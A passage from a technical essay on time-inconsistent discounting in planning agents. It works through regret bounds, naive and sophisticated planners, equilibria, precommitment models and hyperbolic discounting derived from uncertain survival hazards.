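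The hyperbolic agent therefore keeps to its plan here, despite its inconsistent discount function. Even when it reverses, the loss can be small. With k = 0.07, the hyperbolic agent plans at step 1 to leave at step 4, but at step 3 it prefers 0.75 now to 0.8 a step later, which it values at 0.748. It leaves a step early and loses only 0.003 by its original weights. In this environment a hyperbolic agent always leaves eventually, whatever k is, because the growth in the payment must at some point fall below k.

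### When each delay has a price

The constant-horizon agent loses only the payment it never collects. If delay itself is costly, the loss from procrastination has no such limit. Suppose a task costs 10 units of effort and each day of delay costs 1 more. A naive quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 halves all future costs. Doing the task today costs 10, while doing it tomorrow appears to cost 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the agent puts it off. It faces the same comparison the next day. After 30 days, the delay has cost 30 and the agent still has the task to do. *Inconsistent Planning* (2021) makes the general point that as days of procrastination are added, the ratio between the agent's cost and the lowest possible cost can grow without limit.

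The ratio grows much faster if the task becomes harder over time. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a network of states joined by steps that take effort, and shows that a naive agent's total effort can grow exponentially with the size of the network. If the 10-unit task becomes 50% harder each day, the agent with β = 0.5 still puts it off, because 15 units of effort tomorrow seem like 7.5, less than the 10 needed today. After ten days the task takes about 577 units. The paper also proves that any network in which effort grows exponentially must contain a large copy of this procrastination structure.

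### A limit on the loss

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 15 bounds how much a naive agent can lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They measure the loss as regret, which is the value of the best plan at age 1 minus the value of what the naive agent actually does, both by the weights at age 1. In the 2013 version, the theorem states that

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(t − 1, t).

Δ(k, k + 1) measures how much the agent's weights change between ages k and k + 1. For each date from k + 1 onward, take the absolute difference between the weights the agent gives that date at the two ages; Δ(k, k + 1) is the sum of these differences. Since no reward exceeds 1, replacing one set of weights with the other can change the difference in value between two policies by at most this sum. Each replanning can therefore add at most Δ(k, k + 1) to the regret.

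We can choose ε as small as we like, and then choose t so that all rewards from date t onward are worth at most ε by the age-1 weights, whatever the agent does. Changes of plan after that date hardly matter to the agent at age 1, so the sum can stop there. A smaller ε usually means a later t and more terms in the sum. The 2011 version limits the value of late rewards only under the plan that is best at age 1, so it has another term, the distance between the weights at ages 1 and t.

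The bound is easy to misapply to sliding weights. If an exponential agent gives the current reward a weight of 1 at every age, each Δ equals 1, even though the agent never changes its plan and has zero regret. Rescaling does not affect any choice, so before applying the bound we should rescale the weights at later ages to match the earlier ones as closely as possible. This makes every Δ zero for the exponential agent.

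The hyperbolic agent choosing between 16 on day 1 and 30 on day 2 gives the two payments weights of 1/2 and 1/3 on day 0, and 1 and 1/2 on day 1. Halving the day-1 weights gives 1/2 and 1/4, so only the weight on the day-2 payment differs from its day-0 value, by 1/12. Because the rewards are divided by 30 to put them between 0 and 1, this difference is 2.5 in the original units. The agent's actual regret is 2. If the smaller payment were just above 15, the agent would still take it, and its regret would be just below 2.5.

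The two-step agent that never leaves has a regret of 2/3, but the theorem's bound is 2, which is the most any agent could earn over two steps. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for agents that are nearly consistent.

### Rounding errors and shortened plans

Rounding errors can make an otherwise time-consistent agent slightly inconsistent. Suppose an agent uses exponential weights with γ = 0.9, attached to fixed dates, and each weight is wrong by up to one part in a million at every age. The differences between successive sets of weights then add up to less than 0.0002 over the agent's whole life, while a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10. Errors this small cannot make the agent lose a significant amount of reward through endless delay or anything like it.

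A more important case is an agent that can only compute a fixed number of steps ahead. If a consistent agent ignores everything more than N − 1 steps away, its weights are no longer consistent, because at every age one more date enters the window. Each Δ is the original weight of the date that enters. The regret is then at most the sum of the original weights on dates N + 1 to 2N. (Lattimore and Hutter's printed range is slightly different.)

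With γ = 0.9, this sum is 2.27 for N = 10, 1.07 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. Researchers already knew that a long enough plan gives a small error at a single step. Lattimore and Hutter showed that these errors do not build up badly when the agent replans repeatedly. But the weights must have a finite sum for the bound to become small. If an agent gives each fixed date t the weight 1/t, the weights from N + 1 to 2N add up to about 0.69 even when N is very large, so the bound stays large too.

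### An agent that loses almost as much as the bound allows

Theorem 16 in the 2011 paper shows that the bound cannot be much lower in general. The 2013 version corrects the theorem's numbers and lists it as Theorem 17. The theorem's agent gives full weight to every future date before a deadline t, but none to the current step. From the second step on, the agent can leave a corridor, after which it receives the same reward at every step until the deadline. The reward per step is 1 − α if it leaves at the second step, 1 − α² if it leaves at the third, and so on, where α is a small positive number.

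At age 1, the agent plans to leave at the second step, because waiting longer would give up almost a full unit of reward for a tiny increase in the rate. When it reaches the second step, it no longer gives any weight to that step's reward, so waiting appears to lose nothing and the slightly higher rate makes it worthwhile. The agent makes the same choice at every step until the deadline has passed and the rewards are gone. Its regret, measured by its age-1 weights, is (t − 2)(1 − α), and the bound is t − 2 + 2α. The 2α in the bound comes from a small weight on date t, which the construction uses to keep the agent in the corridor at the end. With t = 12 and α = 0.01, the regret is 9.9 and the bound is 10.02.

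Few designers would build an agent that ignores its current reward, so we can infer little from this example about how common large losses are. The hyperbolic agent choosing between 30 and a payment just above 15 is a more ordinary case in which the loss nearly reaches the bound.

### Game search and receding-horizon control

Many working programs plan like a naive constant-horizon agent. In fixed-depth minimax search, a game-playing program looks a set number of moves ahead, assumes that each side will choose its best move, and plays the first move of the best line it finds. After the opponent replies, the program searches again to the same depth.

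Lattimore and Hutter report that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, "presumably because most strategic games don't have a reward structure similar" to their example. They do not test this conjecture on any game. It seems plausible for most positions, since a player who wastes moves usually gives the opponent time to do damage. The danger is greater once a game is nearly won. A chess program that scores a checkmate in three moves as highly as a checkmate in one could keep postponing the mate. Giving quicker wins a higher score, which is a kind of discounting, solves this problem.

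Engineers call the same procedure receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) lists industrial processes, building climate and robotics among its applications. At each step, the controller finds the inputs that minimise the predicted cost over the next N steps, applies the first input, observes the result and plans again. According to *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026), the system may not follow the path the controller predicted. Without constraints on where each plan must end, the path "might run into a dead end", according to *Horizon Adaptation for Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers with guaranteed Degree of Suboptimality* (2011).

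Control engineers have studied how to prevent this. They can require each plan to end in a suitable state, or add a terminal penalty that estimates the penalties beyond the horizon. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, explain that the controller is optimal if this estimate is exact. If it is inexact, the resulting error shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, for the systems they study. A longer horizon helps less reliably when the controller's model of the system is also wrong.

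A terminal value would also solve the two-step agent's problem if it came from a consistent discount function. If the agent discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9 and added the correct value of everything beyond its two steps, it would leave at the third step. Without discounting, no terminal value would help, because leaving later always yields a larger reward and so there is no best time to leave.

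### Inconsistent agents in simulations

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested several agents that learn about an unknown maze while searching it for rewards. All of them discounted exponentially with γ = 0.99, so none was hyperbolic. But they replanned at every step and in most runs looked only 6 steps ahead, whereas covering 95% of the total discount weight would take about 300. Strictly speaking, this cutoff made them time-inconsistent. Theorem 15 guarantees them almost nothing, because its bound is 5.5 and the most they could earn in 6 steps is 5.9.

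Aslanides and colleagues attribute one agent's poor results partly to this short horizon. The agent repeatedly picked a single hypothesis about where the reward was, went to that place and waited there for a while, which was an inefficient way to search. If the place was more than 6 steps away, the agent could not plan a route to it and did nothing useful. They measured rewards and exploration but not changes of plan, so their results cannot show whether the agents also procrastinated.

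Lamont and colleagues ran a hyperbolic agent in a companion experiment. At any step it could collect a reward of 4, or it could take a different action six times in a row and receive 1,000 on the sixth. They varied k from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. According to the published abstract, which corrects a reversed inequality in the preprint, the agent went for the 1,000 when k was below 1.8 and took the 4 when k was above it. At exactly 1.8, it planned at every step to collect one more 4 and then start working toward the 1,000, so it never started. Lamont and colleagues describe this agent as "eternally procrastinating". Over 200 steps it earned 792, compared with 33,000 for the agents that went for the larger reward.

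Hyperbolic discounting alone does not explain this result. With k = 1.8, setting off immediately is worth 1,000/10 = 100, while collecting one more 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89. An agent that calculated exactly would have set off immediately. The simulated agent estimated values by sampling possible futures, and this search may have favored the nearer reward. The exponential agent with γ = 0.4 also settled for the 4s, worth 6.7 in total, although the 1,000 was worth 10.2. Lamont and colleagues say that their results depend on suitable search settings.

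Steeper discounting would cause the same behaviour even without search error. With k = 10 and a ten-step search like theirs, setting off immediately is worth 19.6, waiting one step 20.4 and waiting two steps 18.4, ignoring the small rewards after the 1,000. The agent therefore plans to collect one more reward of 4 and then set off, but at the next step it faces the same choice and waits again.

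## Agents that plan around their future selves

A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what its later selves will choose and plans around those choices. Unlike a naive agent, it considers only plans that its later selves would carry out, because it controls their situation but not their decisions.

Lattimore and Hutter describe this as a game with one player for each time-step. The player at step k chooses only the action for that step. Its payoff is the whole stream of rewards, weighted by the agent's discount vector at age k. All the players receive the same rewards and differ only in how they weight them. If the weights are time consistent, these differences never affect a choice, and every player gets the value of its optimal plan. Economists took up this approach after Strotz, notably Pollak in 1968 and Peleg and Yaari in 1973.

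### Working back from the last choice

Backward induction solves any such game that has a last step. It starts with the last player, which has no successors to consider, and finds that player's best action in every situation that could arise. The player before it then treats those actions as part of the environment and chooses its own best action. This continues back to the first step.

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can go down at the first step, for a reward of 4 and nothing afterwards, or go right for a reward of 1. If it goes right, it can go down at the second step, for a reward of 3 and nothing afterwards, or go right again for a reward of 1, followed by 3 at the third step. At the first step, the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

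| Path | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | (no choice to make) |
| Right, then down | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Right, then right | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent goes right because it expects a stream worth 9. Its second self prefers the immediate 3, which it values at 9, compared with 6 for the alternative, so the first self ends up with a stream worth 5. A sophisticated agent predicts its second self's choice and rules out the bottom row. The remaining options are worth 8 for going down and 5 for going right, so it goes down.

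Predicting its own future choices changes an agent's behavior only if the agent can act on the prediction. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 will choose on day 1 between 16 units that day and 30 on day 2. It has no decision to make on day 0, and on day 1 it takes the 16 whether it is naive or sophisticated. Now suppose it can also end the game on day 0 by accepting 9 units. The naive agent refuses because it expects to wait for the 30, which it values at 10 on day 0. The sophisticated agent accepts because it knows it would take the 16, which it values at only 8.

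A sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one, even by the first self's own standard. With one more day at the start, the agent can accept 5, 9, 16 or 30 units on four successive days. On the first day, these are worth 5, 4.5, 5.33 and 7.5. The sophisticated agent knows that it would accept the 9 on the second day, and since 4.5 is less than 5, it takes the 5 immediately. The naive agent waits for the 30 until the third day, when it takes the 16 instead. By first-day weights, the naive agent does better, with 5.33 against 5. The sophisticated agent makes the best choice given what its later selves will do, but those selves also plan ahead, which leads them to accept a reward earlier.

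### Equilibria without a last step

An agent with no end date has no last self from which to work backward. Lattimore and Hutter therefore look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy under which the self at any one time step cannot gain by changing its own action while all the others follow the policy. This must hold after every history, including those the policy would never produce. Otherwise, the agent could base its plan on a prediction that a later self would act against that self's own interests.

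Theorem 18 in their 2011 paper states that at least one such policy exists for every discount matrix and every environment that satisfies their assumptions for guaranteeing an optimal plan. The proof cuts the game off at step N by setting all later rewards to zero. Backward induction then gives an equilibrium for each N. Because the agent has finitely many ways to act at the first step, infinitely many of these equilibria agree on it. Among those, infinitely many also agree on the second step, and so on. The actions chosen this way at each step make up a policy for the endless game.

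This policy is an equilibrium because any profitable deviation from it would also be profitable in a finite game with a late enough cutoff. The rewards after the cutoff are worth almost nothing to the deviating player, so it would gain almost as much in the finite game. But the policies for the finite games allow no such gain.

The proof doesn't give a unique policy. Lattimore and Hutter's Example 19 returns to the constant-horizon agent with H = 2 that can leave at step t for a payment of t/(t + 1). The agent should stay if its next self will leave, because the next payment is larger, and leave now if its next self will stay, because later payments have no weight. This gives exactly two equilibria, one in which the agent leaves at odd-numbered steps and one in which it leaves at even-numbered steps. The first self gets 1/2 under the odd policy and 2/3 under the even one.

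The same example shows why the proof has to use only some of the finite games. If the game is cut off at step N, the last player leaves, the one before stays, and the pattern alternates back to the beginning. The equilibrium is the odd policy when N is odd and the even policy when N is even. As N grows, the equilibrium keeps switching between these two policies, but the equilibria for even N, taken alone, converge.

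Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the even policy, since it moves first and prefers 2/3 to 1/2. But the second self can reason in the same way. Once the agent has stayed, the second self can leave for 2/3 or switch to the odd policy and expect 3/4 from its successor. If every self picks its favourite equilibrium, the agent never leaves, like the naive one. The agent needs a way to settle on one equilibrium and keep to it, which the theorem does not provide. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

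Even so, an arbitrary equilibrium can be far better than naive planning. The naive quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 forever postpones a task that takes 10 units of effort, with a penalty of 1 unit for each day of delay. If a sophisticated agent with the same weights expects to do the task j days from now, its discounted total for waiting is 1 + 0.5(j − 1) + 5, or 5.5 + 0.5j. This exceeds the 10 units needed today only if j is above 9. The agent can therefore reserve every tenth day for the task. On a reserved day, it does the work because skipping would mean another ten days of delay. The first reserved day can be any of the first ten days, and each choice gives an equilibrium in which the task is finished within ten days.

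### Behaviour that no single discount function produces

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 21 shows that a sophisticated agent cannot always be described as an ordinary planner with different weights. Their proof uses an environment that sends the agent at random into one of two situations. The first is the example with the weights 2, 1 and 2. The second is identical except that the tempting reward at the second step is 1 instead of 3.

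In the altered situation, the second self values going down at 3 and going right at 6, so it goes right. The first self can now count on the stream worth 9, and it goes right too. Reducing a reward has made the path that contains it more attractive. An ordinary planner cannot respond like this. With one fixed list of weights, lowering a reward on the right-hand path can only make that path worse or leave it unchanged, so an agent that went down before must still go down. The only exceptions are exact ties. (Lattimore and Hutter say that an ordinary planner would act identically in both situations. Weights of 1, 1.1 and 0 are a counterexample, since they favor going right in the original and down in the altered version, but this is the opposite of what the sophisticated agent does.)

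Gan and colleagues give an example in which an agent's first action looks strange however patient we assume the agent to be. The agent discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 at every later one. With a constant factor of 0.1, it would stay in the starting state, and with a constant factor of 0.8, it would move to a second state. The sophisticated agent instead moves to a third state, collecting a reward of 4 for the move and 3 at every step afterward. It does this because it predicts that if it stayed, its next self would make a move that brings no immediate reward.

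### Paying to lose an option

The agent would like to bring about the altered situation in Theorem 21, because if it could remove the temptation itself, the value of its best available plan would rise from 8 to 9. People make commitments of this kind when they walk a different route to avoid a tempting shop. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, mention the Christmas clubs of the Great Depression, which forced members to save through the year, and gambling machines that shut down when players reach a limit they set beforehand. An agent that could change its own discount weights could also commit itself that way.

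The hyperbolic agent in the running example would pay to commit itself to waiting for the 30. On day 0, it values the 30 at 2 units more than the 16 it expects to take, so it should pay up to 2 units to make the 16 unavailable. One day earlier, it values the 16 at 5.33 and the 30 at 7.5, so it would pay up to 2.17. Ten days before the first payment, it would pay only about 1.05, because it discounts both payments heavily. On day 1, it would pay nothing, because it prefers the 16.

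An agent may give up less by penalizing an option than by removing it. If taking the 16 on day 1 incurs an immediate fine of more than 1 unit, the net payment is below 15 and the agent waits. If the fine falls due a day later, it must be more than 2 units, because the agent halves it. The agent never pays the fine in either case, so if the fine is free to set up, the agent gets its preferred outcome without losing any reward.

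An agent will pay for commitment only if its preference will reverse and it predicts the reversal. A naive agent values commitment at zero because it believes it will wait anyway. An exponential agent has no use for commitment either, nor does a hyperbolic agent with k below 0.875 or above 7, because their preferences in this choice never change. The example leaves out that commitment also stops the agent from responding to news. If the 30 might turn out to be unavailable, the agent should pay less to give up the 16.

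### A program that learned to commit itself

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, tested whether a program could learn precommitment from its rewards. In their simulation, the program could choose between 10 units of reward after 1 time-step and 50 units after 50 time-steps. Before that, it could decide whether to go on to this choice or to a situation where only the 50 units were available. Each route took 100 time-steps.

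The program contained 1,000 small learners called μAgents. Each discounted exponentially at its own rate and learned its own value for every situation. The program averaged these values and chose at random, favoring options with higher averages. Averaging many exponential curves with evenly spread rates gives a curve close to the hyperbola 1/(1 + t).

After learning, the program preferred the smaller, sooner reward by 5.2 to 1 when it had the choice, but at the earlier decision it preferred, by 2.3 to 1, to remove that choice. Hyperbolic discounting explains the switch. At the moment of choice, the smaller reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the larger one 50/51, or about 0.98. One hundred steps earlier, they are worth about 0.10 and 0.33.

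The program learned a value for the open choice by repeatedly reaching it and usually taking the smaller reward, so the value reflected its own impulsiveness. It therefore decides as a sophisticated agent would, although it has no built-in model of its later selves and does not reason about itself.

Three other reinforcement learning models of hyperbolic discounting failed the test. Each stores a single value for every situation. When a model prefers the smaller reward, it gives the open choice a higher value than the situation with only the larger reward. Discounting both values over the same 100 steps lowers them but keeps their order, so the model never commits. The 1,000 learners avoid this because steep discounters contribute most of the open choice's average value, and their contribution almost disappears over 100 steps. The larger reward's average value comes mostly from shallow discounters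 and shrinks much less.

*A reinforcement learning model of precommitment* offers an account of how a simple learner can commit, but the result is fragile. In a test with k = 5, reducing the number of learners from 1,000 to 100 removed the preference for commitment, although the two averaged discount curves were almost identical. Raising the most patient learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 restored it. Commitment depends on the curve at long delays, where a few very patient learners contribute nearly all the value.

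The claim that the other models cannot commit also may not hold for modified versions of them. *Discounting of reward sequences* reports that one of them, Alexander and Brown's, does commit after a small change, which is to scale its discounting by the reward remaining in a trial instead of the trial's total reward. This result comes from unpublished simulations.

The simulated program committed more often when the delay before the choice was longer, as Rachlin and Green's pigeons did. Steeper discounters committed less often when the choice was 5 steps away, because they still valued the smaller reward highly. They committed more often when it was 100 steps away, because the difference between the two rewards' delays then mattered little and they preferred the larger one.

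It is less clear that people commit for the reasons in these models. Kurth-Nelson and Redish wrote in a 2012 review that nobody yet knew how far commitment depends on insight into one's future impulsiveness. *Conquering the inner couch potato* compared two explanations using people's choices between a small immediate reward and a larger one that required waiting. An explanation based on motivation fitted every participant's choices better than one based on failures of willpower. If that is right, committing does not show that a person expects a preference reversal.

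### Computing an equilibrium

Backward induction takes more computation when the agent is inconsistent. A consistent agent can store one value for each state and reuse it when evaluating the previous step. An inconsistent agent's selves value the same future differently, so each self has to re-evaluate all the later steps with its own weights. With T steps, this takes on the order of T² evaluations instead of T. If the game is endless, the induction also needs a starting point, because there is no last step.

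Gan and colleagues find one for agents that discount exponentially at every step but with a factor that changes as they age. They assume the factor converges to a limit. They work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states and actions, and in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. For most values of the factor, a slight change leaves the optimal policy the same. The policy can change only at finitely many critical values, where two policies are tied. In a choice between 16 now and 30 a step later, the critical value is 16/30.

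If the limit is not one of these critical values, then after some date T the factor stays close enough to the limit that one policy is optimal for all later selves. Backward induction from T then gives an exact equilibrium in which the agent uses the same rule from T onwards. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guaranteed that an equilibrium exists even if the factor does not converge, but it gave no procedure for finding one.

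The procedure can still be very slow. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to any equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. This is true even for an agent that uses one discount factor until date T and cares only about immediate rewards afterwards. By contrast, computers can find an optimal policy in polynomial time when the discount factor is constant and there is no end date.

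The problem is hard because a distant date T can be written in few digits. A T of one million takes only 20 binary digits, but backward induction has to work through a million steps. The problem is manageable if T is small or fixed, so the result applies to planning over very long periods and does not mean that sophisticated planning is impractical in general.

Gan and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. These exist whenever the factor converges, even to a critical value. Computing one requires knowing how soon the factor settles down and that its limit is below 1 by a known margin. The running time grows with the square of the settling time. Ignoring rewards beyond some horizon would not be enough, because there would still be infinitely many selves, each responding to the next. None of these results covers a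 sliding hyperbolic agent, whose weights are not exponential at any age. Gan and colleagues leave other discount functions to future work.

The main results on the existence of equilibria for quasi-hyperbolic agents come from Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's *Markov decision processes with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2021). Gan and colleagues describe the paper as concerning equilibria in which the agent follows the same rule at every date, choosing based only on the current state and possibly at random. According to Cao and Wang's *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026), Jaśkiewicz and Nowak cover very general state spaces and obtain equilibria without randomness only under additional conditions.

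The postponed task shows why randomness helps. No deterministic rule that ignores the date is an equilibrium. If the rule is to act immediately, today's self can leave the task to tomorrow's self, at a cost of 6 instead of 10. If the rule is never to act, the delay costs add up without limit, so doing the task now is better. But if the agent does the task with probability 1/9 each day, it expects 8 more days of delay from tomorrow on. Waiting then costs 1 + 0.5 × (10 + 8) = 10, the same as acting now, so no self gains by deviating. The earlier schedule needed no randomness because it kept count of the days.

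### Why repeated improvement can fail

The standard way to solve a Markov decision process is policy iteration. The program calculates the value of its current policy, switches to the action that looks best in each state, and repeats. With exponential discounting, each round improves the policy until it is optimal. A sophisticated agent has no such guarantee, because a change that helps one self can make another self worse off.

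Cao and Wang give the agent a small bonus, weighted by λ, for acting unpredictably, a method known as entropy regularization. Each self then chooses at random among the available actions, with better actions more likely, and a slight change in the actions' values shifts these probabilities slightly instead of making the agent switch actions outright. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had used this method to prove that random equilibria exist for finitely many states and general non-exponential discounting. Cao and Wang extend the proof to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. They first find an equilibrium with the bonus, then show that as λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem.

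Their convergence result for policy iteration is more limited. It covers discount functions that are averages of exponentials, a class that includes quasi-hyperbolic discounting, since its weights equal β times an exponential curve plus a weight of 1 − β on the present alone. If even the most patient exponential in the mixture discounts steeply enough, and some further conditions hold, the error shrinks by at least a constant proportion in every round. After n rounds, the gain available to any self is at most a constant times

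λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ × (the initial error),

with an extra allowance in states where rewards can be large. The number θ must be below 1. The first term is the price of the bonus, and further rounds do not reduce it. Lowering λ does, but it also raises θ, which is proportional to 1/λ. For a given discount function there is therefore a limit to the accuracy that this guarantee can provide.

Cao and Wang also construct a case where the method never converges. The agent is in a state where it loses 2 units at every step. It can choose any probability a of escaping to a state with no losses, at an additional loss of 4a. Its discount weight at delay t is the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t, and λ is 0.01. If later selves are assumed to stay, the future is valued at about −51, and escaping now is clearly best. In the next round, later selves are therefore assumed to escape at once. This raises the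 value of the future to about −3, which is better than losing 4 by escaping, so staying is best. The calculation alternates between these two answers forever. An equilibrium exists between them, with an average escape probability of about 48% per step, but policy iteration from the usual starting point does not reach it.

Even the existence theorem does not cover the plain hyperbola unless rewards shrink over time, because the proof requires discount weights with a finite sum. Variants that fall faster can meet this condition, but those close to the hyperbola are built partly from exponential curves with discount factors arbitrarily near 1, so they lack the strong discounting that the convergence result requires.

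### Learning an equilibrium from experience

All these procedures assume that the agent knows how its environment works. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) extends the equilibrium idea to reinforcement learning in problems with a fixed final step. The final step makes the equilibrium easier to define because backward induction can start there.

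For problems that never end, Eshwar, Roy and Thoppe (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, analyse the average dynamics of learning. They prove that the action values of any equilibrium that depends only on the current state form an invariant set, so the dynamics can remain there once they reach it. This does not guarantee that learning will reach the set from an arbitrary starting point. They check their claims numerically on a standard inventory problem, in which the agent decides how much stock to order without knowing future demand.

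Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, avoids the game by studying an agent that is bound to the plan it makes at the start. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the best such plan has a simple form. Its value is

r₀ + β(δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …),

and everything after the first reward is β times an ordinary exponential sum. From the second step onward, the agent should therefore follow the policy that is optimal for exponential discounting with factor δ. Only the first action needs separate treatment. Eshwar proves that the optimal policy has this form and gives an algorithm for learning it without a model of the environment.

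A binding plan is much easier to find than an equilibrium, because no later self has to agree to it. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the bound agent waits for the 30 on day 2. A sophisticated agent with the same weights but no way to commit takes the 16 on day 1. The algorithm can find the better plan, but something other than the agent's preferences has to keep the agent from replanning on day 1.

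## Hyperbolic discounting that comes from uncertainty about survival

An agent that faces a known and constant risk of death should discount exponentially. If the agent is unsure how dangerous its environment is, the correct weights are no longer exponential, and for one simple kind of uncertainty they are exactly hyperbolic. This uncertainty justifies the weights that the agent uses on day 0, but it does not justify preference reversals, because the agent should revise its estimate of the danger as it continues to survive.

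### From an unknown hazard to a hyperbola

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, begin with two definitions. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that the agent is still alive at time t. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an agent still alive at t dies, or

h(t) = −(d/dt) ln S(t).

An agent that cares only about expected reward, and has no other reason to prefer early rewards, should value a reward r at time t at S(t)r. The same formulas apply if the agent is sure to survive but the reward may disappear.

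If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt). This equals γ^t with γ = e^(−λ), so a hazard rate of 0.105 a day corresponds to γ = 0.9.

Now suppose that the hazard is constant but the agent does not know its value. The environment is equally likely to be safe, with a 90% chance of surviving each day, or dangerous, with a 10% chance. The agent's chance of surviving the first day is 50%. Its chance of surviving two days is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%, so an agent that survives the first day has an 82% chance of surviving the second. This chance is higher because agents in dangerous environments mostly die early, so those that live longer are mostly in safe ones. The discount rate therefore falls with delay, even though the hazard in each environment is constant.

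Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed which uncertainty produces the hyperbola. The agent needs a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the possible hazard rates before it has any evidence. Sozou's prior is exponential with mean k, so its density at λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are rare but possible. Averaging the survival probability over this prior gives

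S(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all hazards from zero upward. The parameter k, which otherwise just sets how steep the curve is, is now the hazard rate that the agent expects at the start.

The shape of the discount curve depends on the agent's prior over hazards. If every hazard between 0 and m is equally likely, the average probability of surviving to time t is (1 − e^(−mt))/(mt). The table compares three agents that all expect a hazard of 1 but differ in how sure they are of it.

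| Belief about the hazard | Weight at delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.00005 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.05 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.091 |

*Why wait?* (2026) places the hyperbola in a family of discount curves that come from gamma-distributed hazards. The weights are (1 + kt/n)^(−n), where k is the mean hazard. The hyperbola is the case n = 1, and as n grows, the prior narrows around k and the curve approaches the exponential. Agents that are less certain about the hazard discount less, especially at long delays, because only the low hazards matter there.

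This interpretation also explains why hyperbolic weights add up to infinity. The exponential prior puts enough probability on hazards near zero that the agent's expected lifetime is infinite, even though it is certain to die eventually.

### Revising the hazard after surviving

An agent that has survived to time s has evidence about its hazard. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior density of each hazard λ by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving that long under it, and rescales the result. Starting from Sozou's prior, the revised distribution is again exponential, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + ks). The agent should therefore discount from time s with a new and shallower hyperbola. A reward on date t is now t − s away, and its weight is

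1/(1 + k(t − s)/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks) × 1/(1 + kt).

This is 1 + ks times the original weight for every date. An agent is time-consistent if its later weights are proportional to its original ones, so this agent never abandons a plan merely because time has passed.

In the choice between 16 units of utility on day 1 and 30 on day 2, with k = 1, the agent values the rewards at 8 and 10 on day 0 and plans to wait. By day 1 its expected hazard has fallen to 1/2, so it weights a reward one day away by 2/3. It now values the rewards at 16 and 20, twice their day 0 values, and waits as planned.

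| Date of reward | Weight on day 0 | Weight on day 1, hazard revised | Weight on day 1, original curve reapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Day 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

This result holds for any prior, not just Sozou's, because the chance of surviving to t given survival to s is S(t)/S(s), which is the day-0 weight S(t) multiplied by 1/S(s), a number that is the same for every t. For example, the agent with the uniform prior values the payments at 6.9 and 7.4 on day 0, and at 16 and 17 on day 1, so it waits too. In effect, Bayes' rule keeps the discount weights attached to fixed dates instead of letting them move with the present. On any one day the agent's choices look hyperbolic, and it becomes more patient as it ages, but it keeps its plans.

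Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved a more general version. He took Strotz's problem of using up a stock of goods over time and added the risk that the person dies or the stock vanishes. The weight on future consumption is then a survival probability multiplied by a pure time preference, the weight the person would apply if survival were certain. He showed that a person who follows Bayes' rule keeps to the original plan if and only if the time preference is exponential, whatever the shape of the survival probabilities. He describes Sozou's agent as time consistent and credits Omar Azfar with extending the result in 1999 to agents that also have an exponential time preference.

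*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the same kind of falling hazard but claims that preferences "may change" under a hyperbolic discount function. Adding the same delay to both payments can change the agent's choice, but the passage of time alone cannot if the agent uses the revised hazard.

### Broken promises and human lifespans

People in a laboratory may doubt that the experimenter will pay them, even though few expect to die first. Halevy imagines that some promises are always kept and others never are. Suppose half the promises are of each kind and a person has no time preference. A promise of 30 tomorrow is then worth 15, so the person takes 16 today. If the 16 is instead promised for tomorrow and the 30 for the day after, the promises are worth 8 and 15, so the person prefers to wait for the 30.

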